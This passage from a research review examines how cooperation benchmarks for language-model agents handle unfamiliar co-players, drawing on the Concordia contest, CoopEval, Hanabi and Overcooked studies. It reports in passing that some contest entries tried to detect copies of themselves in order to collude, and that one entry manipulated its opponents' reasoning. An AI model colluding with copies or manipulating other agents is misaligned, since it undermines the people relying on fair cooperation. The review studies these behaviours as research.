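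The paper's appendix describes a different calculation for the contest itself. A reward model, a language model used for scoring, gave each agent a return based on the outcomes the game master produced. Smith and colleagues rescaled the returns to between 0 and 1 and used Elo as their main ranking. The ranking therefore still depended on the focal agents' returns, as in Melting Pot. The organisers relied on their choice of scenarios to make high returns a sign of cooperation, but the paper does not report the bots' returns, which would show whether this worked.

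Smith and colleagues rescaled scores using each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum, so that a failed exploiter or a lucky random agent could not distort the scale as they did in Melting Pot. However, a theoretical maximum may be unattainable with a particular set of bots. If the bots in the strike game refuse to strike whatever anyone says, for example, a low score may be the best available.

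### How the entries did

The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The average score was 0.426, though it varied widely between scenarios and approached 0.9 in one.

The organisers compared the entries with a ready-made agent called "rational". According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's results post, *Concordia Contest* (2025), 15 entries did better than the best baseline. After allowing for differences between scenarios, Smith and colleagues found that only five were significantly better than the rational agent. The counts differ because 15 entries had higher Elo ratings than the rational agent, but many of the leads were too small to rule out chance.

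Before the contest, the designers labelled each game with the skills they thought it required. Agents scored lower in games whose labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues estimate that each of these lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. They conclude that agents struggled most when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

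The labels are too closely tied to particular games to support such a specific conclusion. In the paper's list, persuasion applies to every game except *Haggling*, so its effect is hard to separate from whatever else makes *Haggling* different. Following conventions applies only to *Reality Show*, while coordination, hidden information and social networks apply only to *Pub Coordination*. Discouraging antisocial behaviour applies to *Reality Show* and the strike game. The scores show that some of the five games were harder for these agents than others, but an agent could do badly in the strike game for many reasons besides being unpersuasive.

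The published transcripts suggest that some agents had more basic problems. In one *Haggling* game, a merchant called Maeve says she paid two coins each for her apples, but she offers them for one and a half and later for one and a quarter. Unless she is bluffing or can't sell the fruit elsewhere, she is offering to sell at a loss. The language model that Smith and colleagues used to summarise the agents' behaviour still produced a favourable summary, which described her as balancing assertiveness with flexibility, so such summaries are weak evidence of skill.

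Some teams again tried to make their agents recognise copies of themselves. The entry Sherlock looked for likely colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any. Secret AIgent had a clone detector to help identical agents cooperate. Sherlock ranked 23rd and Secret AIgent 20th by Elo among the 25 entries and the rational agent, so trying to detect copies brought no obvious advantage this time. The paper doesn't report how often either entry identified its copies correctly.

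### The final among the leading entries

The leading entries then played one another. The paper gives the number of finalists as five in some places and six in others. The final tables list six agents, but one is the rational agent, which had ranked 16th in the first stage. The Cooperative AI Foundation's post likewise names five entries: three winners and two honourable mentions.

| Agent | Elo in the held-out scenarios | Elo in the final |
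|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| rational_agent | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |
| MegaMind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |

The winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for what the players had in common while also considering its own expected profit. MegaMind tried to choose the best of several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. It placed first with the organisers' bots but last with the other finalists, below an agent it had led by 111 points.

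This looks like a clear example of a ranking that depends on the co-players, but MegaMind's original lead was small. Only 26 Elo points separated the first five entries in the held-out scenarios, and a lead of that size corresponds to a 54% chance of winning, so MegaMind's first place was probably partly luck. Its last place in the final also depends on Elo, because three voting methods put it fourth, ahead of super_agent and the rational agent. All the methods agree on the top three, which makes the winner's result more convincing.

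As in Axelrod's tournaments, the strangers in the final came from people with different ideas about how to play. The organisers have released the entries' code, so other researchers can test new agents with the same strangers. However, all the entries ran on Gemma 2, so they were less varied than agents built on different models would have been.

Finals of this kind also have a drawback, which Caspar Oesterheld explains in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026). If prizes depend on rank, a contestant can gain by lowering a rival's score, even if its own score drops slightly. Oesterheld, writing about tournaments in general, suggests dividing the contestants into two groups. Contestants would play only against the other group and compete for rank only within their own, so they would gain nothing from an opponent's failure.

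In the first stage of the Concordia contest, entries met the organisers' bots, which were not competing for a place, so the incentive Oesterheld describes arose only in the final. Dividing five finalists into two groups would leave each with only two or three opponents, so his method would work better with all 25 entries. There is no evidence that any finalist set out to harm its rivals. But the developers of one entry, peace_agent, said it manipulated its opponents' reasoning. They described the contest as a "zero-sum competitive environment", so they evidently didn't see it as a test of finding mutual gains.

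### Why scores fell in the held-out scenarios

Several participants reported much higher scores in the development phase than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios, which is plausible because the teams had watched the leaderboard and adjusted their agents over two months.

Unfamiliar partners alone can't explain the fall in scores, because the organisers had changed other things too. The stories took place in new settings with different numbers of players. The public scenarios had only cooperative bots, while some of the final ones had uncooperative bots that probably made high scores harder to reach. In a survey after the contest, participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which disrupted their earlier comparisons.

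Separating these causes would require running the same entries, on the same model, in four conditions:

| | Public bots | Held-out bots |
|---|---|---|
| Public settings | Both familiar | Only the partners are new |
| Held-out settings | Only the setting is new | Both new |

Zhang and colleagues used a similar design in their two-goal task. Testers would also need a reference agent to find out whether the held-out bots were harder to earn points with.

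The choice of Gemma 2 makes the low average harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues report that the model sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, and that agents became distracted from their objectives. Participants found that agents' actions often didn't match what they had said. An agent that promises to strike and then goes to work may be untrustworthy, or it may have lost track of its plan. If it lost track, its problem is similar to that of the 2021 cooking agents, which had never learned to cook.

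Running the same scaffolding on a stronger model would help tell these explanations apart. If scores rose with both familiar and unfamiliar partners, the original problem would have been mostly a lack of general ability. If they rose mainly with familiar partners, the agents would still be having trouble with strangers. The 0.426 result comes from a small 2024 model and is a poor guide to how agents built on 2026 models would perform.

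Nobody seems to have done such a rerun or held a second Concordia contest. NeurIPS (2025) listed the MindGames Challenge for language-model agents among its multi-agent contests, but not Concordia. None of the 16 contests that NeurIPS (2026) announced in July 2026 is based on Concordia or Melting Pot. But *CoopEval* (2026), a later benchmark of cooperation among language models, credits the 2024 contest with shifting attention to social dilemmas played in language. Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of the Concordia library in August 2025, so repeating the 2024 test exactly requires the older version 1.8.9.

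## Who the co-players are in other tests of language agents

Outside the Concordia contest, researchers who test language agents in multi-agent settings tend to use other language models, or copies of the model under test, as co-players. These are easier to obtain than purpose-built bots, but they make it harder to tell whether the co-players are really unfamiliar to the agent.

### A language agent among Melting Pot's bots

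In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) ran a language agent on 30 Melting Pot test scenarios from four games: a cooking game, the prisoner's dilemma, and two versions of rock-paper-scissors, one for two players and one for eight. The agent had no training on these games, and its prompts did not mention the kinds of bot it might meet, so it had to work out during the episode what kinds it was playing with.

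Software gives the agent a text map of what it can see, and a pathfinding program turns plans such as "move to these coordinates" into individual steps. The language model does the planning in between. It writes several hypotheses about each other player's strategy and predicts from each one what that player will do next. Every hypothesis has a value V, which changes after each prediction:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

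Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent treats a hypothesis as confirmed once V reaches 0.7. Starting from zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row, which raise V to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. One wrong prediction always brings V back below 0.7, so the agent quickly drops a hypothesis when a bot changes its strategy. But the agent has to risk a defection to tell an unconditional cooperator from a bot that would retaliate.

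Cross and colleagues report that their agent beat three other language agent designs in most scenarios of every game. They also compared it with agents trained by reinforcement learning, some for a billion steps or more. They say in their introduction that the language agent did better than these in three of the four games, but in their list of contributions they say it did better in all four. They ran five episodes per scenario.

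Even three out of four was a striking result for an agent that had never practised. But the language agent got a map and a pathfinder, while Melting Pot's trained agents have to learn to see and move from pixels, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the language agent's lead came from dealing well with unfamiliar players. Cross and colleagues found more direct evidence that adapting to the bots mattered. They tested versions of the agent without parts of its hypothesis system and concluded that checking and refining the hypotheses was critical.

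### Every model against every other

*CoopEval* (2026) instead had six language models play one another: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. It ran every match-up three times in four social dilemmas and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

When the games were played once without additions, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. The researchers therefore added four arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. In the first, the same players meet repeatedly. In the second, partners change every round, but players can see their new partner's record. In the third, players can let a mediator act for them. In the fourth, they can sign contracts that attach payments to particular actions.

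*CoopEval* scores the models in three ways. The first is a model's mean payoff over all match-ups, which amounts to drawing its co-players equally from the six models. The second, called fitness, lets the mix change, as if users kept switching to models that earn more. If $x_i$ is model i's share of the population and $f_i$ is what it earns on average with co-players from the current mix, the standard form of this update is

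$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i\, e^{0.1 f_i}}{\sum_j x_j\, e^{0.1 f_j}}$$

A model's fitness is what it would earn in the final mix, after 1,000 such steps. If one model earns 0.1 points more than another at every step, its share relative to the other's grows about 22,000-fold. Fitness therefore mostly measures how well a model does with the models that make up most of the final mix.

The third score, the deviation rating, ranks the models by how attractive each would be for a user to switch to. It doesn't change if a tester adds exact copies of a model already on the list. This is useful because two of the six players are versions of Gemini 3 Flash, so an equal mix gives that model a third of the co-player places.

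Qwen3-30B's results show how much the mix of co-players can matter. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to pay into a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally. When players could also sign contracts, Qwen3-30B came second in the equal mix. As the mix adapted, Qwen3-30B's relative payoff fell, and it finished second from last. The model had not changed, so the fall was entirely due to its co-players. It had probably earned part of its early score from models that later nearly disappeared.

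The same change appears, but is smaller, in the contract averages across all four games. These averages use a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. A model can score above 1 if others pay it or if it exploits them.

| Model | Equal mix | Final mix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 1.06 | 0.98 |
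| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.37 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 overtakes Qwen3-30B in the final mix. The researchers found that Claude was sometimes too generous with contracts, and that this hurt it less once the models that occasionally defected had become rare. Both models have large margins of error, so the change in ranking could be due to chance.

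*CoopEval* also tested models with new partners. On the same scale, the models averaged 0.59 when they kept the same partners and 0.32 when partners changed every round but came with a record of their recent actions. When the record also covered the partner's earlier partners, the average was 0.23. The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated with someone else than with a partner who had no record. But partners lacked a record only in the first round, so the models may simply have become less cooperative as the game went on.

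*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 11 language models with every type of opponent in a fixed pool. The tests covered 24 games, with 50 episodes for each pairing, both with and without conversation. The paper also reports results for simple programs such as tit-for-tat and for 50 people. Its main results give one set of scores per model and game, so they don't show which co-players a model handled badly.

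### What one different partner can reveal

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, paired four older open models in 50-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. When they asked the models for an action without any reasoning, the three larger models, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, always cooperated with copies of themselves. The smallest, Llama-3-8B, defected almost every time.

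They measured how far each pair's choices were from the equilibrium, in which both players always defect. The distance is 0 at equilibrium and 2 if both always cooperate. Every pair of larger models scored 2.00 in all ten repetitions. Every pairing of a larger model with Llama-3-8B scored between 0.07 and 0.09. If the small model never cooperated, the larger one cooperated in only two or three rounds out of 50.

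Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this contagion and warn that a single such agent can destroy cooperation in a mixed population. Their games had only two players, so they could not show defection spreading to a third. The larger models may just have been protecting themselves, as population G does in the worked example. Pairing them with a defecting partner revealed that their cooperation was conditional, which self-play had not shown.

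Mixed teams did not have this problem in the cooperative card game Hanabi. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models, mostly in teams of two to five copies of the same model. It then tested mixed teams of one Grok 3 mini player and one to four o4-mini players. In the same version of the test, teams of Grok 3 mini copies had averaged 14.9 points out of 25, and teams of o4-mini copies had averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between those two averages.

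Mixing language models may have done less harm than mixing Hanabi agents trained by self-play because language models have not played millions of games developing a private code with one partner. But the test covered only two models, and Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### Copies that know they are copies

When the same model fills every place, the test resembles Melting Pot's universalization mode. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 13 language models in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, and told each model that its co-players were running the same model. Each player made one choice, without communicating. A score of 0 meant the players did as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 meant the best possible joint result, and −1 meant the worst.

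In the two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1.00 in five of seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and a game like *Bach or Stravinsky*. The 11 smaller open models varied much more. They often did well when the players needed to make the same choice, but several scored below −0.5 when the players needed to make different ones. Two copies of a model with the same information tend to reach the same answer, so both may try to go through a door when only one should.

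In team games with four to six players, the smaller models did much worse when they had three actions to choose from instead of two. Sinishaw and colleagues did not run the two strongest models on these games because of the cost.

A model may cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because it knows that the other player will reason as it does, so a high score in this test is not evidence that it will cooperate with strangers. Population K in the worked example would get a perfect score here, although it defects against outsiders. The models in *CoopEval* were not told when they were playing copies of themselves, and nearly all of them defected in single games even against copies. Those were different models, so the comparison only suggests that telling a model it is playing a copy matters. Testing the same model with and without that information would show whether it does.

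### Programs written for unknown partners

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of agents playing with unfamiliar partners in games with a shared goal. A coding agent is a language model that can write, run and revise programs. Each agent had up to two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written partners, and it could test its drafts only in self-play. The finished program then played without further help from the language model.

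The researchers repeated this six times for each model, in separate sessions with differently worded instructions, and paired the resulting programs. One game was *Overcooked V2*, a cooking game in which players see only part of the kitchen and may not know which dish to make. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so partners who misunderstand each other can finish with a negative score.

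The table gives mean scores in the six standard kitchens. The first column shows agents trained by self-play and paired with their usual partner. In all the other columns, the partners come from separate runs of the same method. The third column gives the best result in each kitchen among the earlier methods compared.

| Kitchen | Self-play, usual partner | Self-play, new partner | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
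|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

In the two test-time kitchens, partners have to agree on signals while they play, using the results of their deliveries to check whether they have understood each other. Earlier methods had almost completely failed at this, but the programs could propose a signal, notice when the partner wasn't following it, and switch to another.

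Weaker models did worse. In Test-Time Simple, programs written by GPT-5.5 scored 127 with their own copies but 33 with programs from other sessions. An earlier study, using models of GPT-5.2's generation, had found that such programs coordinated badly even in simple tasks. The newer coding agents used stronger models and could also revise their programs after seeing them play. Revised programs had a higher average cross-play score than first drafts in all 30 combinations of model and game compared.

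The instructions also affected how well the programs played with others. When the researchers asked for the highest self-play score instead, the stronger models wrote programs that did better with copies of themselves but lost more with other programs. The same model can therefore write a program that specializes in playing with its own copies or one that partners well with others, depending on what the user asks for.

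In Yokai, another cooperative card game, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9 when playing with one another in a version where players can forget what they have seen. Pairs of people had averaged 5.7, though in only 25 games.

Hanabi gave the clearest comparison of different kinds of unfamiliar partners. The researchers tested agents with partners from other runs of the same method, bots trained on records of human games, and Will-Hanabi, a community-made bot that follows conventions human players have published.

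| Player | Other runs of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a bonus for randomness | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, given the conventions | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
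| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Off-belief learning is a training method that limits how much agents can infer from each other's past actions. Agents trained with it or with the self-play method in the first row play almost perfectly with partners from other runs but very badly with Will-Hanabi. Judged only by cross-play between runs, both methods would rank far above the coding agents.

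The last row is for a network that trains by self-play but is penalized when it departs from what the coding agent's program would do. This combines the skill from long practice with the program's more widely shared conventions. The network even scored higher with Will-Hanabi than the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scores with its own copy.

### What a language model has already read

Melting Pot's designers controlled everything their agents learned from, so they knew that the agents had never encountered the test bots. This is hard to know for a language model trained on a large share of the internet. The report on Melting Pot 2.0, published in 2022, describes the bots in each scenario and often recommends how to play with them. Cross and colleagues left this information out of their prompts, but it may have been in their model's training data.

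Even a game's name or the labels on its actions can change how a model plays. The larger models in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos' study cooperated in at least 89% of rounds when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", whether or not the prompt named the game. When the researchers renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", the rate fell to 36–52%. In six social dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, it was 0–39%.

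Llama-3-8B changed in the opposite direction, cooperating in 2% of rounds in the named prisoner's dilemma but in about half of them when the prompt presented the same payoffs as a neutral task. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the model was recognising the game rather than reasoning about the payoffs. They paired it with the larger models only in the named game, so its effect on those models might have been different under a neutral description.

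*CoopEval*'s prompts leave out the games' names and replace the actions with codes such as "A1". This makes it harder for a model to recite a familiar answer, but a capable model can still recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs. The models did best in that game, and the researchers suspect this may be because it is simple or because it appears often in training text.

The coding-agent researchers tested whether their models remembered the six *Overcooked V2* kitchens by asking them to name the kitchens, draw them and explain how to coordinate in each. Both Claude models they asked named all six, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra named none, and no model drew a kitchen exactly. GPT-6 Astra's programs still beat every earlier method, so it had probably not memorised solutions.

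The researchers also designed two new kitchens. In one, self-play agents scored 90 with their usual partner and 31 with a new one, while GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 74 with their own copies and 66 with programs from other sessions. In the other, the self-play agents fell from 80 to 36 and GPT-6 Astra's programs only from 81 to 77. These results are better evidence than the memory test, because a model can benefit from something it has read without being able to name it. But general advice on working with strangers, such as avoiding arbitrary signals, could still have helped the models. They could have read plenty of it, and their instructions included some.

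Prior reading also has limited value. GPT-6 Astra scored 85% when the researchers tested its recall of the human Hanabi conventions, but its programs averaged only 12.09 with Will-Hanabi. The average rose to 19.98 after the researchers supplied the conventions and told the coding agent that its partners would follow them. Part of the improvement may have come from having the exact text to consult, but knowing a convention is also less useful to a player who doesn't know whether its partner is following it.

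A language model that has read about Melting Pot's bots also has to find out which kind it has met. For such a model, "held-out" can reasonably mean that it doesn't know which kind of partner it has, even if it has read about that kind. This is a narrower test than Melting Pot's designers intended, because the model may not need to work out for itself how to treat each kind of player.

Testing the broader ability would require bots whose behaviour is unlikely to appear in any training text. Testers could make the bots after the model's training ended and keep them private. They could also give the bots randomly chosen rewards, as *ZSC-Eval* does, so that their behaviour doesn't follow a well-known strategy.

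### Whether another company's model is a stranger

Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so they may be more similar than a tester would expect from their names. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos' study, Llama-3-70B cooperated as reliably with the two large Qwen models, which come from another company, as with its own copies, but cooperation broke down when it played Llama-3-8B, from its own family. In these pairings, a co-player's company was a poor guide to whether cooperation would hold.

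The coding agents' programs also worked with programs written by other companies' models. In *Overcooked V2* and Yokai, pairs of programs by different models did better than the best earlier methods did when each was paired with another run of itself. The best results tended to come from pairing programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while some other pairs lost more performance.

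This result may mean that the programs are good at adapting to whoever they meet, or that similar training led the models to the same ideas about what a sensible partner does. The researchers acknowledge that shared knowledge may have helped, and point out that people also rely on a common understanding when they work with strangers. The reason may not matter much to a company that wants its agents to work with other companies' agents, but it matters a great deal if the next partner is a person, an old hand-written program or a model trained in an unusual way.

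Partners that no language model wrote help to separate the two explanations. Without the conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 19.34 with bots trained on human games, almost as high as the 19.50 they scored with one another. With Will-Hanabi they scored only 14.87. So they could play well with some of these unfamiliar partners, but not equally well with all of them.

### How far the idea has spread

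Tests with unfamiliar co-players don't appear to have become a routine part of evaluating language models. *CoopEval* looked at three public leaderboards that together tracked hundreds of benchmarks in April 2026, and found only two entries that involved several agents. One was Vending-Bench, which mainly tests whether an agent stays coherent over a long period, and the other was a group of tests of financial knowledge. Companies may run tests that the leaderboards don't list, but developers who compare models on these sites will learn very little about how the models treat unfamiliar co-players.

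Researchers have shown more interest in the problem of unfamiliar co-players than in Melting Pot's solution to it. Xie and colleagues cite both Melting Pot papers as related work on how behaviour generalises, but their benchmark tests whether a model's actions, reasoning and messages agree. *CoopEval* cites the reports on the Melting Pot and Concordia contests but uses neither contest's bots. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* is about unfamiliar partners throughout, but it builds on research into *Overcooked* and Hanabi and cites neither Melting Pot nor its contest. Three papers are too few to measure Melting Pot's influence, but they suggest that cross-play between available models has been easier to adopt than a hidden set of bots.

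One likely reason is the work involved, since somebody has to make the bots and keep them secret. The coding-agent researchers also object in principle, arguing that a set of partners can be varied and held out without resembling anyone the agent is likely to meet. They therefore used only bots based on human games or human conventions in their tests with outside partners.
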